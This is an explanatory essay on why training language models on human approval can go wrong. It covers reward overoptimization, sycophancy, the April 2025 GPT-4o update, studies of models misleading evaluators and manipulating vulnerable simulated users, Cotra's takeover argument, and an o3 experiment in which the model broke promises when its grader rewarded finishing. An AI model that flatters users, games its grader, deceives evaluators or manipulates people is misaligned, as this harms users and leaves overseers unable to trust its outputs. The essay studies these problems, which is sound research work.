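In practice RLHF adds another source of error, because the policy is trained against a reward model that only approximates the raters' judgments. Gao and colleagues measured how much damage this does. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

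The researchers then optimized language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Because they had the gold model, they could track the true score as well as the proxy score.

The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

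R = d(a − b × d)

where R is the gain in true score and d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, to take made-up values, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5 the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they stood up better to optimization, and more training data also helped.

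Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise follow bell curves with equal variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true score on average, so the average true score keeps rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those on which the reward model trained. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will push answers past the length where that holds. Gao and colleagues had seen models in other experiments write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

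In the comments on Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue, one commenter pointed out that extreme selection on a flawed score can still deliver unlimited true value if very good outcomes are more common than very large errors. Another replied that this assumes the error is independent of the true value, when the two are usually linked. The first commenter agreed that independence was an extremely strong assumption and probably the biggest weakness of the theorems behind the claim. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured supports the second commenter's view, at least for reward models of that period.

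Those experiments used GPT-3 models, and later work has revised the details but found much the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new law from information theory that accounts for 97 to 99 percent of the variation and fits better than the alternatives they tried. They still describe performance that can level off or get worse beyond a certain amount of optimization.

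### Stopping in time

No developer trains a model that learns ratings perfectly and maximizes them without limit. Moderate optimization gives most of the benefit, and Gao and colleagues' curves show real gains before the peak. In their experiments, the penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. It ended the movement sooner but didn't improve quality for a given amount of movement. They also calculated that collecting fresh ratings and retraining the reward model several times during training should raise the final true score. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion, so a more capable model isn't automatically worse in this respect.

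This is a good reply to anyone who thinks item 20 describes present training. But to stop in time, developers must know when quality has started to fall. Gao and colleagues knew because they had defined the gold model as correct. They acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover a further gap, between what raters choose and what people actually want. Developers can use fresh human ratings to catch a reward model that has drifted away from its raters, but not to find where the raters themselves are wrong. For example, collecting more ratings from the same camera would not have exposed the problem with the 2017 team's robot hand.

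Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating their results to systems capable of actively manipulating the reward model, which theirs were not.

### Why would biased ratings be lethal?

Tyre began the dialogue by objecting that a reward model slightly off in a predictable direction should lose us some value in some places, and asked why it would kill us.

Wentworth agreed that small errors are fine. But he thought the word "bias" was misleading, because it suggests that the data are roughly right, when human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. He argued that a powerful AI will bring about situations nobody anticipated, so the reward model has to be approximately right *everywhere*. Tyre thought that enough data might achieve this. Given a trillion examples of happy people, a system might learn everything that matters about happiness and leave open only harmless questions,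 such as whether the happy people are biological or simulated.

Wentworth answered that a system can understand happiness without pursuing it. Training rewards high ratings, so a system that pursues ratings does better whenever ratings and happiness differ. With enough power, it might fill the rating database with approvals or lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. Tyre replied that training would punish anything resembling this. A system might also learn that hurting people is bad long before it understood how the rating process worked.

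Tyre then saw a problem with his own hope. The system has to generalize from its examples, or training it not to stab people with pine-handled knives wouldn't stop it from using birch-handled ones. But it must not generalize so far that it replaces the separate lessons with the single rule of doing whatever the raters would score highly. That rule fits the training data better than "don't hurt people" does, because it also predicts the raters' mistakes.

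Item 20 doesn't settle where a real network would end up between those two points. Wentworth himself noted that training on labeled examples could simply work even if the item is true, since it concerns only systems that do optimize hard for the labels. Experiments are needed to find out whether models come to aim at reward. Tyre came to think the argument was a good guess about superintelligence, but said that GPT-4 had made him trust such arguments less.

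Tyre and Wentworth also agreed that the problem would largely disappear if raters knew everything. Tyre proposed a weaker condition, that the AI should know nothing its raters don't, and Wentworth thought that might be enough to make the ratings non-lethal.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his response to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano concedes much of item 20, though he doesn't cite it by number. He writes that there is probably no reward function we would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He expects an AI trained on human judgments to eventually learn the errors in them and repeat those errors in new situations, with catastrophic results. Even flawless training data might not prevent this, because an AI that already has a model of people can use it to predict their judgments, including the mistaken ones.

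Christiano hopes for a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". He rejects Yudkowsky's sudden jump, in which people align a weak system and must then trust it at a far higher level of intelligence. He expects training to continue while capabilities grow gradually, with developers learning from failures along the way. He also thinks that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it.

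Some of DeepMind's alignment researchers reached a similar position. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the opinions of eight of them, two of whom commented on item 20. One mostly agreed with the item but called it misleading, because a major hope is to keep the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit errors in the oversight. The other accepted the item and was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback.

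These replies don't dispute Yudkowsky's first two premises. They propose keeping the AI from ever becoming strong enough, relative to its overseers, to exploit their mistakes. They defend training in which the overseers improve, and ordinary RLHF doesn't include that improvement.

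## Why does training on approval produce flattery?

Sycophancy is the best-documented case of a model learning a mistake from its human raters. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training makes the model agree more often. But training on approval sometimes makes a model less sycophantic, and Shapira and colleagues worked out when each happens.

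### When training increases agreement

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user. Training gives each answer a weight of e^(β × reward), where β is the optimization pressure. Shapira and colleagues proved that training increases agreement exactly when agreement is positively correlated with this weight among the starting model's own answers. When β is small, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

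The proof is short if there are only two possible answers. Let p be the starting probability of the agreeing answer, r₁ its reward, and r₀ the reward of the correction. With these weights, the new probability of agreement is

p′ = p e^(βr₁) / Z, where Z = p e^(βr₁) + (1 − p) e^(βr₀)

Subtracting p from both sides and simplifying gives the change:

p′ − p = p(1 − p) × (e^(βr₁) − e^(βr₀)) / Z

Z is always positive, and so is p(1 − p) unless the model always gives the same answer. Agreement therefore rises if r₁ is larger than r₀ and falls if it is smaller. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the model changes little at first.

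Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, as with the popular myth discussed earlier. The reward gap is again ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The table shows how often the trained model agrees, depending on how often it agreed before training.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
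| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

The same mild bias in the ratings makes an undecided model start flattering users at β = 5 but barely affects one that was already firm.

When a question has many possible answers, the average reward for agreeing or correcting can be a poor guide to which one training will favor. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, nine corrections in ten have a reward of 0, and the tenth is excellent and has a reward of 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so training that changes the model only slightly increases agreement. But at β = 1, a model that started at 50 percent agreement would end at about 15 percent, because the excellent corrections have such large weights. A few unusually charming flattering answers could instead increase agreement.

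Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing answer can seem kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may have the same misconception as the user and pick the answer that looks right. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than using independent raters does.

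### What raters and reward models prefer

Perez, Ringer and colleagues documented this behavior well before this theory appeared. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), they gave models multiple-choice questions from users who first introduced themselves as holding some view, for example on politics or philosophy. Models trained with RLHF tended to pick answers that matched the user's view.

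*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found similar behavior in open-ended answers from five assistants then in use, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

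Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to find out whether ratings were responsible for the flattery. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

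*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* compared persuasive sycophantic answers with truthful ones on prompts about 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The bare corrections gave no explanation, so the reward model may partly have been favoring detail. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, although for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45 percent of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the truthful explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

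Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but the same kind of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The theorem allows both results, since the effect depends on the starting model's answers as well as the reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction more directly, using prompts that contained a user's mistaken guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the corrections did on the rest.

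When the researchers had a separate model generate several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of answers for the first group of prompts and fell for the second. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. One weakness is that the model was given different instructions for the agreeing and correcting answers, so they may also have differed in tone. Some of the reward gap could reflect higher rewards for encouraging language.

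### Is flattery already there before RLHF?

Raters' preference for agreement looks weaker in a larger analysis by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026). The paper distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement with a user's claims. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in votes from users of the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

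Much of this preference was harmless, because raters often favored agreement with true claims. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

These averages are small, but small biases can still matter. Excluding ties, raters in the Anthropic dataset picked the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time, close to the 60 percent in the worked example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model can learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where agreeing was right, but they did not train a model on the ratings to test this.

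A more serious challenge to the charge is that much of the flattery may arise before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open model families through training and measured sycophancy on three benchmarks. After learning from example answers but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Sharma and colleagues had earlier noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

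*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but that a later attempt with OpenAI's models of this kind did not. It attributes part of this disagreement to measurement. A model may change its answer after a user objects because the user's claim strongly influenced it or because it held its first answer only weakly. Later training affects how firmly a model holds its first answer far more than how strongly the user's claim influences it, so counting changed answers can mislead.

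The theory of amplification describes what training does to answers a model already gives, so it can hold even if flattery didn't originate in RLHF. But the evidence from open models undercuts the claim that ratings are the main source. RLHF can still be criticized because it should have removed the problem. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it out, and Claude 2's did not.

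### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a company making its model more sycophantic involved feedback from users, not paid raters. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment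 isolating the effect of the buttons.

People who press those buttons are usually rating answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect such ratings to be the most biased. But if OpenAI's account is right, another reward in the same training process had been limiting flattery. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against this mixture of rewards than against all training on feedback.

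The checks before release failed in a similar way. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and its results on OpenAI's standard behavior tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the signals from users were positive. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

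### People trust the flattering model more

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that users like flattery. If they disliked it, their feedback would discourage it. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used general requests for advice, statements describing harmful actions, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong.

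The technology news site The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans and asked whether that was wrong. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o told the person that they were not in the wrong, praised their intention to clean up, and called the lack of trash cans unfortunate.

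Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The paper doesn't spell it out, but this appears to mean percentage points. The models' rate was 48 above a human baseline of 39 percent on general advice, 51 above a baseline of zero on the Reddit posts, and 47 above the baseline on the third dataset, for an average of 49. The 51 can only be percentage points, because a relative increase from zero is undefined. If the other figures are also percentage points, the models endorsed about 87 percent of the actions in the general requests, more than double the human rate. A 49 percent relative increase would put their rate at only about 58 percent.

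For the general requests and the harmful actions, these rates count only answers that explicitly took a side. For the 3,027 general requests, that left a median of 885 answers per model. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), so the results are for models that their developers have since replaced.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read an answer that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattered participants in that experiment rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the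 imagined disputes.

Participants still rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chats they also trusted the flattering model 8 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. Telling people that an answer came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiments compare flattery with disapproval, not with balanced advice. Some of the gap in ratings may come from people disliking a harsh chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took "neutral" answers as agreement.

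They also didn't train a model on these ratings. But they show why more feedback of the same kind wouldn't correct the problem, and why a company could favor flattery without any bias in its reward model, just by choosing the version of a product that people like and return to most.

### What the fixes change

Some recent models show very little sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models about 3,300 messages in which a fictional user made a claim, and measured how often each model wrongly went along with it. The rate ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent, with some Claude models close to zero. Modern assistants evidently don't have to flatter users at the higher rates, though we can't tell from a model's low score how its developer achieved it.

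Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message increased wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The problem persists in real conversations on sensitive topics. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quoted in May 2026, reports sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships.

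Most fixes that change the ratings are still proposals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement when users need correcting. Sharma and colleagues suggest assisting raters or combining more people's judgments, though combining judgments wouldn't correct a misconception that most raters share.

Changing the reward has more evidence behind it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the two-answer example the right penalty is 0.41, which cancels the reward gap exactly. In general it is

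λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

where m₁ is the average weight e^(β × reward) of the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of its corrections. They proved that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. They have not trained a model with it. They do cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic.

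The penalty keeps flattery from increasing but doesn't remove existing flattery. A model that agreed with a false belief half the time before training would still do so afterward. If most sycophancy is present before preference training, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* found, developers would need a larger penalty or better example answers to reduce it.

A change to the reward that required no new ratings also helped. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Answers selected by the new scores were less sycophantic than answers selected by the old ones. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from flattering ones better than its ordinary scores showed.

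Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily reduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on instructions that emphasized such values wrongly agreed 39.9 percent of the time, against 36.9 percent when the instructions emphasized their opposites. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

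Other fixes don't change the ratings or the reward. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by changing the model's instructions. Its longer-term plans included testing for sycophancy before each release and blocking a launch if the results were bad. For systems that keep profiles of their users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a task calls for factual correction.

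Crude attempts to reduce agreement can also discourage a model from agreeing with users who are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that fixes should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reasons. The proposed penalty avoids this problem in principle because it applies only when the user's belief is false. However, someone has to know that the belief is false and recognize when an answer implies agreement with it. Developers can easily check whether muscle turns into fat, but they will find it much harder to set the penalty for questions on which they and their raters share the user's mistake.

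## Do models trained on approval learn to deceive the people who rate them?

A flattering answer usually tells people something they already believe. Critics of RLHF worry more about deception, in which a model gives people *new* false beliefs and gets a better rating for it, for example by inventing evidence for a wrong answer. The worry combines three claims that need different evidence:

- *Incentive*: some misleading answers earn higher ratings than honest ones.
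- *Effect*: ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading in practice.
- *Aim*: models come to pursue the reward itself, and are honest only where they expect honesty to pay.

Few people dispute that training on approval can reward a model for misleading its raters. The robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball earned approval, and Lang and colleagues worked out when hiding an error message earns a higher rating. But this incentive may have no effect if the model never tries the misleading answer, or if correct answers earn higher ratings. A model can also mislead people without aiming at their approval.

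### A test with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked whether a model would learn to mislead people under ordinary training, when nobody had told it to deceive or built a reward for it to exploit. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks with known right answers.

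In the reading task, the model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model against two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They could look at the story, but the average story was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read.

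In the coding task, the model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied mostly on a few simple tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves.

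The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, which is the false-positive rate.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Coding, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The paper's main figures are the increases of 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward model and 18.3 points for coding.

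Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the change. The evaluators hadn't become lazier either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The starting model also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, though it passed only 26.8 percent of the problem's full set of tests. The starting model's program passed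 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the evaluators' testing.

The researchers also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward seems to be the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

Wen and colleagues then tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had spotted flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. This may be because the RLHF model often didn't detect its own errors. In that case, "misleading" would describe its outputs better than "deceptive".

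### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this experiment and began by rerunning its code for the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they report that their trained models gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5 percent of the time.

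The cause seemed to be that the models received too little of the story. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. For 86 to 88 percent of the questions, they did not. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without any of the story. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't have recognized it, and training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

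Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. The reward hacking disappeared. Reward still rose during training, but accuracy now rose with it, from 49 to 72 percent. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50 percent, the same as guessing between two answers.

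This seriously weakens the reading result, but the check covers only one of the three settings. The 24.1-point headline figure comes from a different setting, which used the task-specific reward model, though that model hadn't seen the stories either. Chandna and colleagues also recruited no human evaluators. A model that is right 72 percent of the time still gives wrong answers, and the false-positive rate measures how often evaluators accept those. Nobody knows whether people would accept them more often after the repaired training than before it.

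A control run complicates the explanation. The researchers kept the new model and the reasoning step but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but one of the other changes was enough to stop accuracy from falling as the reward rose. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute all of the reward hacking to the missing text, which goes further than this control run supports. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. Their definition would therefore miss a model whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues described.

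They did not retrain the coding model. They found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. It is unknown how much of the 18.3-point increase this accounts for.

The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model's information by design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentioned this, and that the human judges in the earlier research it drew on had other help checking arguments.

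The defense has some merit, because real raters often judge claims they can't verify, and the experiment suggests that training can make a model more convincing when its grader can't tell which answers are correct. But the paper presented the result as a consequence of standard practice, and a developer who wants correct answers about a story would normally let the model read it. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. The repaired run is modest evidence that a reward model trained on general preferences can favor accuracy when it has the relevant facts.

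### Why users may be easier to mislead than paid raters

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in real products, but through feedback from users, which they call "importantly different" from that of paid annotators. The 2025 GPT-4o update also involved user feedback, though it was more a case of flattery than planned deception.

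An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), suggests a reason for the distinction. Williams and Carroll trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled everyday use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

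Some made-up numbers show why training can favor targeted manipulation. Suppose vulnerable users rate manipulation +1, other users rate it −1, and everyone rates an honest answer 0. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a model that manipulates everyone averages −0.96, and an honest model averages 0. A model that manipulates only the vulnerable users averages +0.02, so training favors it. The other 98 percent never see the manipulation, so they never penalize it. A developer who read 100 random conversations would find about two cases of manipulation on average, and would have a 13 percent chance of finding none.

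A paid rater usually judges an answer to someone else's prompt. A reply that exploits a user's loneliness may please that user, but the rater can see the manipulation. Raters also follow written instructions, and a developer can check their work against known answers. The developer then pools their choices into one reward model, so a tactic that works on one unusual rater has little effect. These safeguards don't protect against mistakes that most raters share, or against claims they have no time to check.

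The distinction isn't always clear in practice. The general reward model in the reading experiment was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts, and in the repaired run it still led to more accurate answers. Those votes were about ordinary requests, whereas Williams and Carroll built environments in which manipulation could win approval. Their experiments with simulated users show what a model can learn from feedback it can game, but they don't measure how often real users' feedback would teach it the same thing.

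### Cotra and Turner on whether reward becomes the goal

Everything so far could happen in a model that has no notion of a rater. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that a powerful model would come to have one, and would act on it. The argument appeared in a long essay called *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. It imagines a company that trains a single model with human feedback on a very wide range of tasks:

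1. Understanding people, and understanding its own training, helps the model with its tasks, so training builds up both kinds of understanding.
2. Raters make mistakes, so an honest answer sometimes scores worse than one that flatters them or hides a problem.
3. A model that works out what will score well, and does that, therefore beats a model that is always honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
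4. Punishing the deception that people catch teaches the model not to get caught at least as much as it teaches honesty.
5. Once the model is powerful enough that people can no longer correct it, it has no reason to go on behaving well.

Playing the training game helps a model even if its goal is something other than reward, because a model that scores badly gets changed. Cotra's conclusion depends on the assumption that developers take only basic precautions.

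In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner disputed the idea behind step 3. Turner argued that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to change a network. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behavior, and the network need not value reward or even represent it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash and picking it up. If the robot later discovers the button, it may understand what the button does and still not want to press it, because training has not strengthened a desire for button presses.

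If Turner is right, Yudkowsky's warning about maximizing ratings matters less than it seems. A reward that would be disastrous as a goal could still train a model well if it strengthens the right habits. The same reasoning applies to Cotra's step 4, since what a model learns from punishment depends on what it was computing when it misbehaved.

Turner's argument doesn't rule out a model that aims at reward. If a model sometimes reasons about its grader during training, and scores better when it does, the process Turner describes will strengthen that reasoning too. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general claim that a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets the pattern selected. How common the pattern ends up also depends on how likely it was at the start. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds a reason to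 take reward-seeking seriously. The goal is simple, and a model that has it doesn't need to work out why a high score would serve some other purpose. The disagreement between Cotra and Turner then depends on whether models in particular training runs start to reason about their graders, and whether that reasoning raises their scores.

### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

A model that does what its grader rewards is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developer intends, because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behavior changed to match.

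The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and users who preferred double ones. For another, they described the reverse. The preferences had to conflict because, when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that others wanted the same thing.

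The measure of reward-seeking is the difference

R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

where f is a behavior, such as using single quotation marks, and R is how often the model shows it. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader more than the other party.

In the most striking test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

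| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing, OpenAI's leaders want honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version's rate of 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so they hadn't taught it to lie. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

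Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, the model's average tendency to side with the grader also grew during training. The growth was clear on simple Python problems but uncertain on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leaders, the model's tendency to favor one side changed much less.

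Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. However, one model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model, whose base version already favored the grader. The method also gave higher scores to models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

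Other companies' models also show signs of reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found traces of such reasoning in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.

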